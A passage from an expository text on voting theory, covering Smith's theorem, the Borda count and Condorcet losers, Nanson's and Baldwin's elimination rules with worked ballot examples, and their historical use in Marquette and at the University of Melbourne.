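In the nine-voter election A also has five of the nine first places, so a rule that stops at a majority would elect A. With one BAC ballot and one CAB ballot added, A has 2k + 1 of the 4k + 3 first places, just short of half, but still beats each rival by one vote. A has the lowest score once k(2s − 1) exceeds 2s. Stopping at a majority therefore does not make any scale with s above ½ Condorcet-consistent.

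The ballots on which scales below ½ fail to elect the Condorcet winner are single-peaked, with A between B and C, while those on which scales above ½ fail are not. On three-candidate single-peaked ballots, the middle candidate is never last and so scores at least s on each of the n ballots and at least sn in total. This total is at least the average score, (1 + s)n/3, whenever s is at least ½. An end candidate who is the Condorcet winner has more than half of the first places and always outscores the candidate at the other end. All scales from Borda's to Coombs's therefore elect the Condorcet winner on such ballots. *Scoring Run-off Rules, Single-peaked Preferences and Paradoxes of Variable Electorate* studies elimination rules with this property.

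### Smith's theorem for any number of candidates

The same idea works for m candidates. Borda's scale has equal steps, so on any other scale there is some place i where two neighbouring steps differ. In other words, the points for places i − 1 and i + 1 together do not equal twice the points for place i. The following steps build an election that defeats the scale:

1. For each place on the ballot, take two sets of ballots. Each set puts A in that place and lists the other candidates in every possible order, once each. A now ties with every rival head to head, and all candidates have the same score.
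2. If two appearances in place i earn more than one in place i − 1 and one in place i + 1, replace both of A's sets in place i by one set in each of the neighbouring places. If they earn less, replace one set in each neighbouring place by two sets in place i.
3. Copy all these ballots many times and add one ballot with A first.

The exchange in step 2 lowers A's score and shares the lost points equally among the rivals, but it does not change A's average place. Moving A up one place in one set wins as many votes against each rival as moving A down one place in another set loses, so A still ties with everyone. The extra ballot in step 3 turns these ties into one-vote wins. With enough copies of the other ballots, the extra ballot cannot make up A's shortage of points, and the rule drops A.

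The theorem still applies if the scoring scale changes as candidates are eliminated. The construction applies separately to each number of candidates, so a Condorcet-consistent rule of this kind needs Borda's equal steps in every round with three or more candidates. Borda scores are sufficient because a Condorcet winner's score is always above the average and so is never the lowest.

Smith takes position scores as given, while Freeman and colleagues start from general conditions on a rule that ranks all the candidates. The rule must treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, and removing the last-placed candidate must leave the order of the others unchanged. If two separate electorates place some of the same candidates last, the combined electorate must place exactly those shared candidates last. The only rules that meet these conditions, along with a technical condition on very large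 groups of voters, are those that eliminate candidates one at a time by some position score. Baldwin's rule is the only one of these that is also Condorcet-consistent. Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022), in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, compare the three best-known cases. Elimination by Borda scores always puts a Condorcet winner first, and elimination by last places always returns the ranking shared by a majority of voters, if there is one. Neither rule has both properties, and elimination by first places has neither.

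Lederer objects to the condition on combined electorates, writing that "we struggle to see why this condition would be desirable". His own characterisation of Coombs's rule relies partly on a stability condition, which requires the bottom part of the result to stay the same when a voter swaps two candidates whom that voter ranks above everyone in that part. The objection weakens the case for using position scores. It does not affect Smith's theorem, which only identifies which scores to use once a designer has chosen to use them.

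### The Borda count and the Condorcet loser

A companion result to Smith's theorem is that the Borda count is the only single-round scoring rule that never elects a Condorcet loser. Merlin (2003), in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, credits this result to Smith and to Fishburn and Gehrlein's *Borda's rule, positional voting, and Condorcet's simple majority principle* (1976).

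With three candidates, every scale other than Borda's elects a Condorcet loser in some election. Reversing every ballot in the table above proves this. The large blocks stay the same and the odd ballot changes from ABC to CBA, so A, who beat both rivals by one vote, now loses to both by one vote. A candidate who earned p points on a ballot under the scale 1, s, 0 earns 1 − p on the reversed ballot under the scale 1, 1 − s, 0, so the lowest scorer becomes the highest. Under plurality, for example, if nine voters cast 2 ABC, 2 ACB, 2 BCA and 3 CBA, A wins with four first places but loses to both rivals 5–4.

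Eliminating candidates one at a time thus prevents a Condorcet loser from winning under any scale, whereas in a single round only Borda's scale does so. The Borda count's guarantee covers only the top and bottom of the order. Merlin notes that a Condorcet loser can still finish second and a Condorcet winner next to last.

The uniqueness result also depends on the size of the electorate. Okamoto and Sakai (2019), in *The Borda rule and the pairwise-majority-loser revisited*, showed that it does not hold for any fixed number of voters. With three candidates and six voters, every scoring rule passes. The reason is simple arithmetic. A Condorcet loser has at most two votes against each rival, or four pairwise votes in all. A first place uses two of them and a second place uses one, so the candidate's best possible records are:

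- two first places, worth 2 points;
- one first place and two second places, worth 1 + 2s;
- four second places, worth 4s.

The average score is 2 + 2s, and none of these exceeds it. A Condorcet loser can therefore never win outright with six voters. At best, it can share a three-way tie when s is 0 or 1, as A does under plurality with 2 ABC, 2 BCA and 2 CBA.

The safe range around ½ narrows as the number of voters grows. On the scale 1, ½, 0, a Condorcet loser falls at least half a point short of the average. With n voters, changing the middle value from ½ to s moves that gap by at most 2n/3 times the size of the change. Any s within 3/(4n) of ½ is therefore safe, which for 100 voters means from about 0.493 to 0.507. The same calculation shows that elimination with such an s never drops a Condorcet winner. Okamoto and Sakai proved the converse for the Condorcet loser, that each scoring rule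 other than the Borda count fails for all electorates above some size that depends on the rule.

A rule close to Borda's fails less often. Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes calculate that the failure rate falls from 4.7 per cent under plurality to 1.3 per cent at s = 0.2 and 0.1 per cent at s = 0.4, then rises again beyond s = ½, reaching 4.5 per cent at s = 1.

But a scale closer to Borda's does not do better in every election. Doi and Nakamura proved that for any two different scoring rules other than the Borda count, each elects a Condorcet loser in some election where the other does not. Take 10 BAC, 10 CAB and 1 BCA, where A loses to both rivals 11–10. With s = 0.6, the scores are 12 for A, 11 for B and 10.6 for C, so A wins. Plurality, which is much further from Borda's scale, gives A no votes and elects B. The percentages therefore suggest that a scale near Borda's will fail less often,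 but they do not guarantee that it will do better on a particular set of ballots.

### Removing several candidates at once

Davies and colleagues extend Nanson's cut-off, which drops every candidate whose score is at or below the average, to any scoring rule. When the score is the number of first places, the resulting method can elect a Condorcet loser.

In the 12-voter example, A has 5 first places, B has 4 and C has 3, so the average is 4. The cut removes B and C together, so the last-contest argument fails because there is no final contest between two candidates. A is elected despite losing head-to-head to both B and C.

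A strict cut, which removes only candidates below the average, keeps B in this election, and B goes on to win. With other ballots, however, it can elect the Condorcet loser. Suppose 100 voters cast 40 LAB, 30 ABL and 30 BAL ballots. The average is 33⅓ first places, so A and B are both eliminated and L wins, although L loses to each of them 60–40. L would also win with 31 ABL and 29 BAL ballots, so the result doesn't depend on the tie between A and B. Eliminating one candidate at a time would remove either A or B, and the other would then receive those votes and beat L 60–40.

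Counting last places does not solve the problem. If two voters rank the candidates BAC, two rank them CAB and one ranks them CBA, then B and C have two last places each and A has one. The average is 1⅔, so a rule that eliminates every candidate with more last places than average eliminates both B and C. A wins, even though it loses to each of them 3–2 in pairwise comparisons.

A cut at the average fails for every three-candidate scale except Borda's. In the reversed elections above, A is a Condorcet loser with the highest score. Once k is large enough, both rivals score strictly below the average, so even a strict cut removes them together and leaves A. Borda scores avoid this because a Condorcet winner always scores above the average and a Condorcet loser always scores below it.

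## Nanson's rule: eliminating everyone not above the average

Edward Nanson was professor of mathematics at the University of Melbourne from 1875 to 1922. He presented his single-seat elimination rule, which uses the average Borda score as its cut-off, to the Royal Society of Victoria on 12 October 1882 in the paper *Methods of Election*. *Methods of Election* set out to prove that no method then in use met his fundamental condition that a result must not contradict the wishes of the majority, and to supply a method that did. Nanson later argued for proportional representation in an 1899 booklet, *Electoral Reform*.

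### The rule and the methods it was to replace

Nanson rejected a two-stage count that Condorcet proposed in 1793 and that Geneva seems to have used for some time. A candidate with a majority of first places wins at once. If nobody has one, each ballot gives one vote to its first choice and one to its second, and the highest total wins. In *Condorcet's Practical Method*, Nanson tried this on 16 electors who cast 5 ABC, 5 CBA, 2 ACB, 2 BAC and 2 CAB. A and C have seven first places each, so the count goes to its second stage. B wins that stage with 12 votes to A's 11 and C's 9, even though B loses to each of the others 9–7 in head-to-head contests.

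Instant runoff (which Nanson called "Ware's method") and the Borda count can both fail to elect a Condorcet winner, but neither can elect a Condorcet loser. Nanson therefore overstated his case when he concluded that every method he had examined could elect a candidate who would lose to every rival head-to-head.

His own rule keeps the ranked ballots and repeated counts of instant runoff but measures candidates by Borda's points:

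1. Work out the Borda scores of the candidates still standing.
2. Remove every candidate whose score is not above the average.
3. Repeat until one candidate remains.

On the 16 ballots above, A scores 18, C 16 and B 14, and the average is 16. Nanson's rule eliminates B, who is below the average, and C, who is exactly at it. That leaves A, the Condorcet winner, after a single count.

Other elections need a second round. In Nanson's example against the Borda count, five of twelve electors vote ABC and two vote ACB. If the other five vote BCA, the scores are A 14, B 15 and C 7, so the Borda count elects B even though seven electors rank A first. Nanson's rule removes only C, who is below the average of 12, and A then beats B 7–5. Nanson believed that nobody before him had noticed this flaw in the Borda count, though it follows from Borda's own calculation of how many first places guarantee a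 win.

With three candidates, *Method Proposed* predicts that a single count will settle the election about half the time. The highest candidate must be above the average and the lowest below it (unless all three are tied), and Nanson thought the middle one was equally likely to be above or below it.

### Proof of the two majority guarantees

Nanson gave the general proof in *Cases of More than Three Candidates*. Suppose there are 2N voters, so that N is half the electorate, and n candidates A, B, C and so on to P are still standing. Write ab for the number of voters who prefer A to B, and ba for the number who prefer B to A, so that ab + ba = 2N. A's Borda score is A's total vote across all head-to-head contests:

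A's score = ab + ac + ad + … + ap.

This sum has n − 1 terms, one for each rival.

The average follows from the number of points on a ballot. Each ballot gives out 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2 points, so all 2N ballots together give out Nn(n − 1). Dividing by the n candidates gives

average score = N(n − 1).

Suppose A is a Condorcet winner. A majority prefers A to each rival, so each of the n − 1 terms in A's score is greater than N, which puts A's score above the average of N(n − 1). Later rounds have fewer candidates but the same head-to-head votes, so the argument applies again with a smaller n, and A survives every round. Since A is above the average, at least one other candidate must be below it, so every round removes someone until only A remains.

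If A is instead a Condorcet loser, each term is less than N, so the sum is less than N(n − 1) and Nanson's rule eliminates A in the first round.

In the 12-voter example, N is 6 and the average score is 12. C's terms, 7 and 8, are both greater than 6, and A's, 5 and 5, are both less. B has one term above 6 and one below, 7 and 4. The scores are therefore 15 for C, 10 for A and 11 for B, so the rule removes A and B together and elects C.

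The last-contest argument cannot explain this result, since there was no last contest. The same cut applied to first-place votes elects A. Borda scores make the cut safe because a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest always scores below the average, whoever else is eliminated in the same round. The Condorcet winner is never eliminated. Removing B early does no harm, because B would have lost to C in a final contest.

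### The two-group theorem

Nanson then proved a more general result that covers both of these guarantees. Suppose the candidates divide into an upper group and a lower group, and every member of the upper group beats every member of the lower group head to head. Nanson's rule must then elect someone from the upper group. The two guarantees are the special cases where the upper group contains only a Condorcet winner or the lower group contains only a Condorcet loser.

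Let the upper group have l members and the lower group m, so that l + m = n. The proof adds up the scores of the whole upper group, which consist of two kinds of votes:

- Votes in contests between two members of the upper group. There are l(l − 1)/2 such pairs, and each pair contributes both ab and ba, which add up to 2N. The total is Nl(l − 1).
- Votes that members of the upper group win against members of the lower group. There are lm such numbers, and each is greater than N because the upper candidate wins. Their total is greater than Nlm.

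The combined score of the upper group is therefore greater than

Nl(l − 1) + Nlm = Nl(l + m − 1) = Nl(n − 1).

Dividing by l shows that the upper group's average score is greater than N(n − 1), the average for all candidates. At least one member of the upper group must therefore be above the overall average and survive the round. The upper group's survivors still beat any remaining members of the lower group, so by the same reasoning at least one member of the upper group survives every later round.

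The proof is shorter with pairwise margins. In the sum of the upper group's centred scores, the margins between its members cancel, leaving only their margins over the lower group. These are all positive, so the sum is positive and at least one member has a positive centred score.

The theorem guarantees that at least one member of the upper group survives each round, but not that all of them do. A candidate in the lower group can even lead a round. With 5 ABC, 2 ACB and 5 BCA ballots, the upper group is A alone, yet B has the highest first-round score.

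There is often more than one way to divide the candidates. If the majority order is A, B, C, D, the upper group could be A alone, A and B, or A, B and C. Nanson pointed out that since the theorem holds for every such division, the winner must belong to the smallest upper group. That group is the Smith set, which Nanson described 91 years before Smith's 1973 paper.

In the earlier election with 5 ABCD, 10 BACD, 41 CABD and 44 DABC ballots, instant runoff elected C, who is outside the Smith set. The Borda scores are 205 for A, 125 for B, 138 for C and 132 for D, with an average of 150. Only A is above the average, so Nanson's rule eliminates the other three and elects A in one round.

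### Choosing within a majority cycle

If the Smith set has several members, the theorem does not determine which of them wins. Nanson claimed that in these cases the result "cannot be shown to be erroneous". Whichever member of the smallest group wins, no one can prove by dividing the candidates into groups that someone else should have won.

This defence is weak because it would apply equally well to drawing lots within the Smith set. It would also excuse some poor results. For example, if three voters cast ADBC, BCAD and CADB, then A beats D, D beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all four candidates are in the Smith set. But electing D would be hard to justify, since every voter prefers A to D.

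Nanson's rule avoids that mistake. If every voter ranks X above Y, X has the higher Borda score in every round that includes both, so Y can never outlast X. On these three ballots, the scores are A 6, C 5, B 4 and D 3, with an average of 4.5. The rule eliminates B and D, and C then beats A 2–1.

With three candidates, the rule settles a cycle by a simple principle. Following *Method Proposed*, let N + a voters prefer B to C, N + b prefer C to A, and N + c prefer A to B. The Borda scores are then

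A: 2N − b + c, B: 2N − c + a, C: 2N − a + b,

and the average is 2N. If a, b and c are all positive, the majorities form a cycle. Suppose a is the smallest, so that B's win over C is the narrowest of the three. C's score is above the average, because b is greater than a. B's score is below it, because c is greater than a. B goes out. If A goes out too, C has already won, and if A survives, C wins the final contest. The rule therefore elects the candidate whose one defeat is the narrowest, which amounts to ignoring the weakest of the three majorities. A cycle with exactly equal majorities puts all three at the average, and then only a tie-break can decide.

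In *Condorcet's Theoretical Method*, Nanson compared this with what Condorcet had written about cycles, taking a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3. In one passage, Condorcet prefers the candidate who beats the most rivals and, among equals, the one who either wins by more or loses by less. Each candidate here beats one rival, but A has the largest win and C the smallest defeat, so this does not decide between them. In another passage, Condorcet rejects the proposition with the smallest majority, which makes C the winner. Nanson's rule also elects C. A and C each score one above the average and B scores two below, so B is eliminated and C then beats A.

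Ignoring the weakest majority is a reasonable way to choose because it overrules as few voters as possible. But it still overrules a majority, and a voter in that majority can fairly object that the Condorcet criteria consider only which candidate each majority prefers, regardless of its size.

For more than three candidates, Nanson had no precedent to follow. He found Condorcet's general rules "hardly intelligible" and thought it hopeless to work out what Condorcet had meant. His own rule also becomes harder to defend there, because candidates outside the Smith set can affect which member of it wins. Suppose nine voters cast 3 ABCD, 1 ADBC, 2 BCAD and 3 CADB. A beats B 7–2, B beats C 6–3 and C beats A 5–4. D loses to A 9–0, to B 5–4 and to C 8–1. The Borda scores with and without D are:

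| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D stands | 20 | 13 | 16 | 5 | 13.5 |
| D does not stand | 11 | 8 | 8 | – | 9 |

Without D, only A is above the average, so A wins. With D, Nanson's rule eliminates B and D in the first round and C then beats A 5–4, so D changes the winner despite having no chance of winning. C's large win over D lifts C above the average, but B's narrow win over D leaves B below it, which eliminates the only candidate who could beat C. Both A and C are in the Smith set, so neither result contradicts the theorem.

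### Shortcuts and incomplete ballots

Nanson expected each round to remove about half of the candidates, so eight candidates would need about three rounds. A round may, however, remove only one candidate. Condorcet had calculated that comparing 20 candidates in pairs means examining 190 propositions, and comparing 40 means examining 780. Nanson admitted that his own rule would still be tedious with very many electors unless there were very few candidates. For such elections he thought Ware's method much more practical, because it counts one vote per ballot and, after the first round, re-examines only a small fraction of the ballots.

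To save work, he suggested that officials first count how often each candidate is first and last. Before calculating any scores, they could then elect anyone with more than half of the first places and exclude anyone with more than half of the last places. Electing a majority's first choice is safe, since that candidate is the Condorcet winner. Excluding a majority's last choice is also safe if there is a Condorcet winner, but in a cycle it can change the result. In the nine-voter election, D is last on five ballots. A wins if officials exclude D beforehand, but C wins under the rule as Nanson defined it.

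Another of Nanson's shortcuts, for three-candidate elections, works only for scores above 3N. He wrote that any candidate with 3N votes or more has an absolute majority and may take the seat at once. With 2 ABC and 2 BAC ballots, N is 2, and A and B both score exactly 3N = 6, but neither has an absolute majority.

The proofs assume complete ballots. When a voter marks only some of the names, *Statement of Method* gives one vote to the lowest name marked, two to the next lowest, and so on up to the highest. A ballot with a single name therefore gives that candidate one vote, however many rivals there are. Suppose six voters mark only A, and five mark B first and C second. A scores 6, B 10 and C 5. Only B is above the average of 7, so B wins, although six of the eleven voters chose A.

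The proof requires each candidate's score to equal the sum of their head-to-head votes, which is no longer true here. The equality is restored if a voter who expresses no preference between two candidates gives each of them half a vote. On the same eleven ballots, A then scores 12, B 13 and C 8, with an average of 11. C is eliminated, and A beats B 6–5.

### How later authors described the rule

Niou (1987), in *A note on Nanson's rule*, reported that much of the literature on collective choice had misstated Nanson's rule, and showed that the misstated versions could elect different candidates. Nanson's rule always elects a Condorcet winner, but Niou gave a counterexample to the claim that it also satisfies a weaker version of this condition, which deals with candidates who tie some of their contests.

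Fishburn (1990) replied with a two-page paper in the same journal, *Public Choice*, titled *A note on “A note on Nanson's rule”*. Loose descriptions still appeared after this exchange. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Note on an Axiomatization of the Baldwin Rule*, describe both Nanson's and Baldwin's rules as repeatedly eliminating the candidates with the lowest Borda score, which is correct only for Baldwin's. They distinguish the two rules in their longer paper.

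### Marquette, Michigan, 1918–1933

Marquette, Michigan, used Nanson's method for municipal elections. Voters authorised a preferential system in April 1917, and the city commission adopted Nanson's by ordinance in August 1918, according to Gruber's local newspaper article *Nanson's voting method* (2025). Gruber calls Marquette the only city to adopt it. However, Hoag and Hallett write in *Proportional Representation* (1926), in passages that Schulze quotes, that Wakefield, also in Michigan, adopted the method but never used it because of doubts about whether it was constitutional.

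The Marquette count reversed the points, so a lower total was better. With three candidates, a first choice earned one point, a second choice two and a third choice three. If a voter marked only one name, the other two candidates received two and a half points each. The city attorney described this as distributing five points per ballot, but his figures add up to six. The even split is equivalent to giving half a vote for each unexpressed preference, so the Condorcet guarantee also held for incomplete ballots.

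Officials divided the grand total by three and eliminated every candidate with more points than this average. A candidate exactly at the average stayed in, so the Marquette system, as Gruber describes it, was the strict Nanson rule.

In 15 years only three elections had more than two candidates and so needed the count:

| Year | Office | Candidates | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Supervisor | Three | Not close |
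| 1928 | City commissioner | Anderson, Eldredge, Janzen | Eldredge |
| 1932 | City commissioner | Anderson, Eldredge, Schon | Anderson |

In 1920 the problem was the ballot paper, which had a blank space for each candidate where voters expected a box. Officials threw out at least 100 ballots, although they counted every wrongly marked ballot if they could tell what the voter intended. Voters and candidates accepted the result. Hoag and Hallett thought that uncertainty about the effect of second and later choices might sometimes have serious consequences, but the city clerk told them this had not happened in Marquette. He could have based this on only one contested count.

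The 1928 election caused far more anger. Many people considered Simon Anderson and Ralph Eldredge the best-qualified candidates and William Janzen the weakest, yet Janzen and Anderson finished within a few points of each other behind Eldredge. An unsubstantiated rumour spread that Eldredge's and Janzen's supporters had agreed to give each other their second choices, so that Anderson would get third-choice points from both groups. The tactic was at least possible, because under Borda scoring, unlike instant runoff, ranking a strong rival last hurts that rival immediately.

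Anderson won in 1932, with Peter Schon second and Eldredge third, and announced that he would immediately move to repeal the ordinance under which he had been elected. The city repealed it in February 1933 and returned to plurality voting. Goto and Nakada, citing Gruber, attribute the repeal to the complexity of the count. Gruber gives at least as much weight to the complaint about manipulation, and also reports objections that the system was hard for voters to understand and costly and complicated to run.

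The winner of each of the three contests also had the most first choices, so Marquette's more complicated count elected the same three people as plurality voting would have, given the same first choices. Gruber suggests that the system lasted 15 years mainly because the city so rarely had to use it.

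## Baldwin's rule: eliminating the lowest Borda score

In 1925, the University of Melbourne set up a joint conference to choose a voting method for its elections. The conference wanted a system that required a majority and judged Nanson's the best available, but feared that the count would take too much labour unless there were few candidates. *The Technique of the Nanson Preferential Majority System of Election* (Baldwin, 1926) describes how the university solved this problem and how the first elections went. The new statute kept Nanson's scores but removed only the lowest-scoring candidate in each round. Voting theorists now call this method Baldwin's rule. Total Vote Runoff, a modern American proposal, is the same rule.

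Baldwin presented his procedure as a way to carry out Nanson's system, with a departure "in one detail only". He pointed to a precedent in Nanson's own 1882 paper, where the Trinity College Dialectic Society already excluded only the lowest candidate. Nanson's cut at the average had saved a good deal of time, but with Melbourne's way of recording the votes, an extra round took only a few minutes, so Baldwin preferred the procedure he considered more rigorous.

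### The table of preferences

The time saving came from a table that George Hogben, a New Zealander, had published in 1913. Each candidate has one column and one row, and the entry in column P, row Q is the number of voters who prefer P to Q. A Borda score is a sum of pairwise votes, so each column adds up to that candidate's Borda score. The count then has three steps:

1. Enter the preferences for every pair of candidates in the table.
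2. Add up the columns, and strike out the column with the lowest sum together with the matching row.
3. Repeat step 2 until two candidates remain, and elect the one whom a majority prefers to the other.

Nobody has to look at the ballots again between rounds. To fill another vacancy, officials remove the winner and start again with all the other candidates.

Hogben (1919), in *Alternative Vote*, a letter to a Wellington newspaper, gave an election that shows what the table can reveal. The 400 ballots are 20 ABC, 120 ACB, 40 BAC, 110 BCA, 70 CAB and 40 CBA. B leads on first places with 150, followed by A with 140 and C with 110. Instant runoff drops C and elects A by 210 to 190. The table gives a different picture:

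| Voters who prefer the column's candidate to … | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 190 | 220 |
| B | 210 | – | 230 |
| C | 180 | 170 | – |
| Sum | 390 | 360 | 450 |

C is the Condorcet winner because it beats both rivals, and B is the Condorcet loser because it loses to both. Plurality voting would elect B. Baldwin's rule eliminates B, which has the lowest Borda score, and C then beats A 220–180.

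Hogben wrote that one way of counting "in every case gives the true result without a mistake". According to *Preferential Voting*, a 1934 newspaper report, a speaker at a New Zealand Legion meeting called the "Nanson-Hogben system" mathematically perfect and said it had stood the test of Victoria University Council elections. Both claims are too strong, because when the majorities form a cycle, no result agrees with all of them.

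### Half preferences for unranked pairs

The Melbourne statute let voters number as many or as few candidates as they liked and give several candidates the same number. If a voter expressed no preference between two candidates, each received half a preference. If a voter left three or more unranked, officials applied the same rule to each pair of them.

Baldwin insisted that the system "is not a system of allotting marks". A ballot shows only which candidate of each pair the voter prefers. If it shows no preference between P and Q, both get the same credit, and whether that credit is a half or nothing doesn't affect their head-to-head contest.

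The value does matter when officials choose whom to eliminate. Suppose 16 voters cast 3 ABC and 3 ACB ballots, while five mark only B and five mark only C. A beats B 6–5 and beats C 6–5, with five voters silent each time, and B and C tie 8–8. The column sums depend on what a silent ballot is worth:

| Credit for an unexpressed preference | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Half a preference each | 17 | 15½ | 15½ |

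With no credit, A has the lowest sum and is eliminated, even though it beats both rivals. Half preferences prevent this, as they do under Nanson's rule. They also make the two entries for each pair add up to the number of voters, so officials need to tabulate only one side of the table's diagonal and can fill in the other by subtraction.

### The elections of December 1925

The university tried the method that December in elections for the Council, with 6 candidates and 1,550 voting papers, and the Standing Committee of Convocation, with 9 candidates and 688 papers. The scrutineers worked in pairs. One read out the names on a ballot in order, covering each candidate's row with a strip, while the other put a stroke in the uncovered spaces of that candidate's column. Only Baldwin and the returning officer had done this before. The scrutineers found ordinary papers easy but needed some practice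 with incomplete or bracketed ones.

About 12 scrutineers spent some 13 hours on the papers, a third of it opening envelopes and checking voters' names. Baldwin estimated that an inexperienced pair could record 1,000 preferences an hour. A ballot with n candidates contains n(n − 1)/2 preferences, so N ballots and m scrutineers need about

N × n(n − 1) / (1000m) hours.

This comes to 8 hours for the two elections together, close to the nearly 9 hours left after the envelopes. The smaller election took slightly more recording than the larger one because it had nine candidates, and so 36 preferences per ballot, while the larger had six candidates and 15 preferences per ballot.

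Baldwin thought the work manageable for up to ten candidates. For a single vacancy with more than ten candidates, he proposed first rejecting some by running instant runoff backwards. The candidate with the most first places is set aside and the votes are recounted, until one candidate is left, who is rejected. This process is repeated until ten remain. It cannot reject a Condorcet winner, because the rejected candidate has lost a head-to-head contest with the last candidate set aside, and a Condorcet winner never loses such a contest.

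If there were also more than five vacancies, Baldwin used ordinary instant runoff to fill the extra ones. He argued that the result would be wrong only if a candidate finished at least six places away from their position under Nanson's system, and he dismissed the chance of this as infinitesimal. Such a displacement is possible, since instant runoff picks the second-worst candidate from a long list in some contrived elections.

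*Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules* reports that Melbourne used the two rules from 1926 to 1982 and that the University of Adelaide has used them since 1968.

### Condorcet winners and the Smith set

Baldwin's rule is Condorcet-consistent for the same reason as Nanson's. A Condorcet winner's Borda score is above the average in every round, so it is never the lowest.

The argument extends to the Smith set. Suppose the count has removed all but one member of the set, while some candidates outside it remain. The last member beats each of them and is therefore the Condorcet winner among the remaining candidates. The rule cannot remove that member, so it always elects someone from the Smith set.

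### A Condorcet loser can survive early rounds

Nanson's rule always removes a Condorcet loser in the first round, but Baldwin's rule does not always do so. Suppose three voters rank the candidates ABC and two rank them CAB. C is the Condorcet loser, losing to each rival 3–2. The Borda scores are 8 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C, so Baldwin's rule first eliminates B, which loses to A 5–0. C then loses to A 3–2 in the final round. As under instant runoff, a Condorcet loser can reach the final round but cannot win it.

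The order of elimination is therefore an unreliable guide to who is weakest. Here it puts C second, although B beats C. Boehmer and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations comparing several methods with the Kemeny ranking, which disagrees least with the voters' pairwise preferences. Eliminating candidates from the bottom often agreed with the Kemeny ranking on the top places. Repeatedly placing the highest scorer next in the ranking and recounting the remaining candidates' scores matched the bottom places better.

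Baldwin overlooked how a surviving Condorcet loser can affect the other candidates. His statute allowed the returning officer to use any shortcut mathematically equivalent to the full count. The shortcuts he listed as equivalent included placing a candidate last immediately if more than half of the voters ranked that candidate last, or if that candidate lost every head-to-head contest. Like Nanson's similar shortcut, both can change the winner when the other candidates form a cycle.

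For example, suppose 37 voters cast 18 ballots ranked ABCD, 1 BCAD, 6 DBCA, 10 DCAB and 2 CDAB. D is last on 19 ballots and loses to A and B by 19–18 and to C by 21–16. Among the others, A beats B 30–7, B beats C 25–12 and C beats A 19–18.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full count, first round | 67 | 51 | 52 | 52 |
| Full count, second round | 37 | out | 40 | 34 |
| Shortcut, after removing D | 48 | 32 | 31 | out |

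The full count eliminates B and then D, and C beats A 19–18. With the shortcut, D is eliminated first, C then has the lowest score of the remaining three and is eliminated, and A beats B 30–7. D cannot win either way, but the timing of D's elimination determines whether A or C wins. Baldwin's shortcuts for placing candidates first cannot change the winner of a single-seat election, because they apply only to a Condorcet winner.

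### The 14-voter example

When there is no Condorcet winner, Nanson's and Baldwin's rules can elect different candidates. In the 14-voter example, the ballots are 6 ACB, 5 BAC and 3 CBA:

| Voters who prefer the column's candidate to … | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 3 |
| B | 6 | – | 9 |
| C | 11 | 5 | – |
| Borda score | 17 | 13 | 12 |

The average Borda score is 14. Nanson's rule removes B and C together and elects A. Baldwin's rule removes only C, and B then beats A 8–6.

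A beats C 11–3, C beats B 9–5 and B beats A 8–6, so the majorities form a cycle. Each candidate beats one rival and loses to the other, so there is no Condorcet winner or Condorcet loser, and all three are in the Smith set. Neither result therefore breaks a majority principle.

Electing A overrules the 8–6 majority for B over A, while electing B overrules the larger 9–5 majority for C over B. A is therefore the better choice under the principle of ignoring the weakest majority. A defender of Baldwin's rule can answer that Nanson's rule eliminates B before a contest with A that B would have won. But B reaches that contest under Baldwin's rule only by scoring one point more than C. If B had been eliminated first, A would have beaten C easily.

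Margins show exactly when the rules part in a three-candidate cycle. Suppose B beats A by a, A beats C by b and C beats B by c, and a is the smallest of the three. The centred scores are

A: b − a, B: a − c, C: c − b.

Nanson's rule elects A, whose one defeat is the narrowest. Baldwin's rule also elects A if 2c is greater than a + b, because B then has the lowest score. If 2c is less than a + b, C has the lowest score and B wins. Here a = 2, b = 8 and c = 4, so 2c is 8, a + b is 10, and Baldwin's rule elects B.

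A's 11–3 win over C therefore makes A lose the seat, because it eliminates the only candidate who beats B. If A had beaten C only 9–5, with the other two results unchanged, B would have had the lowest score and A would have won under both rules.

### Ties for the lowest score

In Melbourne, if two candidates tied for the lowest sum, the one who lost their head-to-head contest was eliminated. If that contest was also tied, or if three or more candidates tied for the lowest sum, the returning officer decided whom to eliminate.

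That decision can determine the winner. With one ballot each of ABC, BCA and CAB, all three candidates score 3. B wins if the officer removes A, C wins if the officer removes B, and A wins if the officer removes C.

The way a two-way tie is broken can also decide the winner. In the earlier nine-voter election, with 3 ABCD, 1 ADBC, 2 BCAD and 3 CADB, Baldwin's rule removes D first. The scores are then 11 for A and 8 each for B and C. B beats C 6–3, so the Melbourne rule removes C, and A then beats B 7–2 to win. If B were removed instead, C would beat A 5–4 and win.

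Other versions treat ties differently. Goto and Nakada remove all candidates tied for the lowest score together, which also elects A in the nine-voter election. *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules* breaks ties by a fixed order of the candidates, so a candidate's place in that order can decide the winner.

None of these choices affects the two majority guarantees. A Condorcet winner is never among the candidates tied for lowest. Removing all the tied candidates at once can elect a Condorcet loser under instant runoff, but not under Baldwin's rule, because some other candidate always scores above the average and stays in.

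### How hard it is to check every way of breaking ties

Another approach, called parallel-universes tie-breaking, tries every possible way of breaking the ties and counts a candidate as a winner if they win in at least one of them. It gives no candidate an advantage for their name or place on a list, but it can take a lot of computation.

Mattei, Narodytska and Walsh (2013) proved in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?* that deciding whether a given candidate can win in this sense under Baldwin's rule is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed order of elimination, but no known method always finds one quickly, or rules one out, when there are many candidates. A fast method would also solve a large class of other problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

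The proof starts from one of those problems, exact cover. We are given q items and a list of triples of them, and must decide whether some of the triples together contain every item exactly once. Mattei and colleagues turn any instance of this problem into an election, adapting a construction from earlier work on how hard it is to calculate a strategic vote. The election has one candidate for each item, one for each triple, a favoured candidate p, and two others, b and d.

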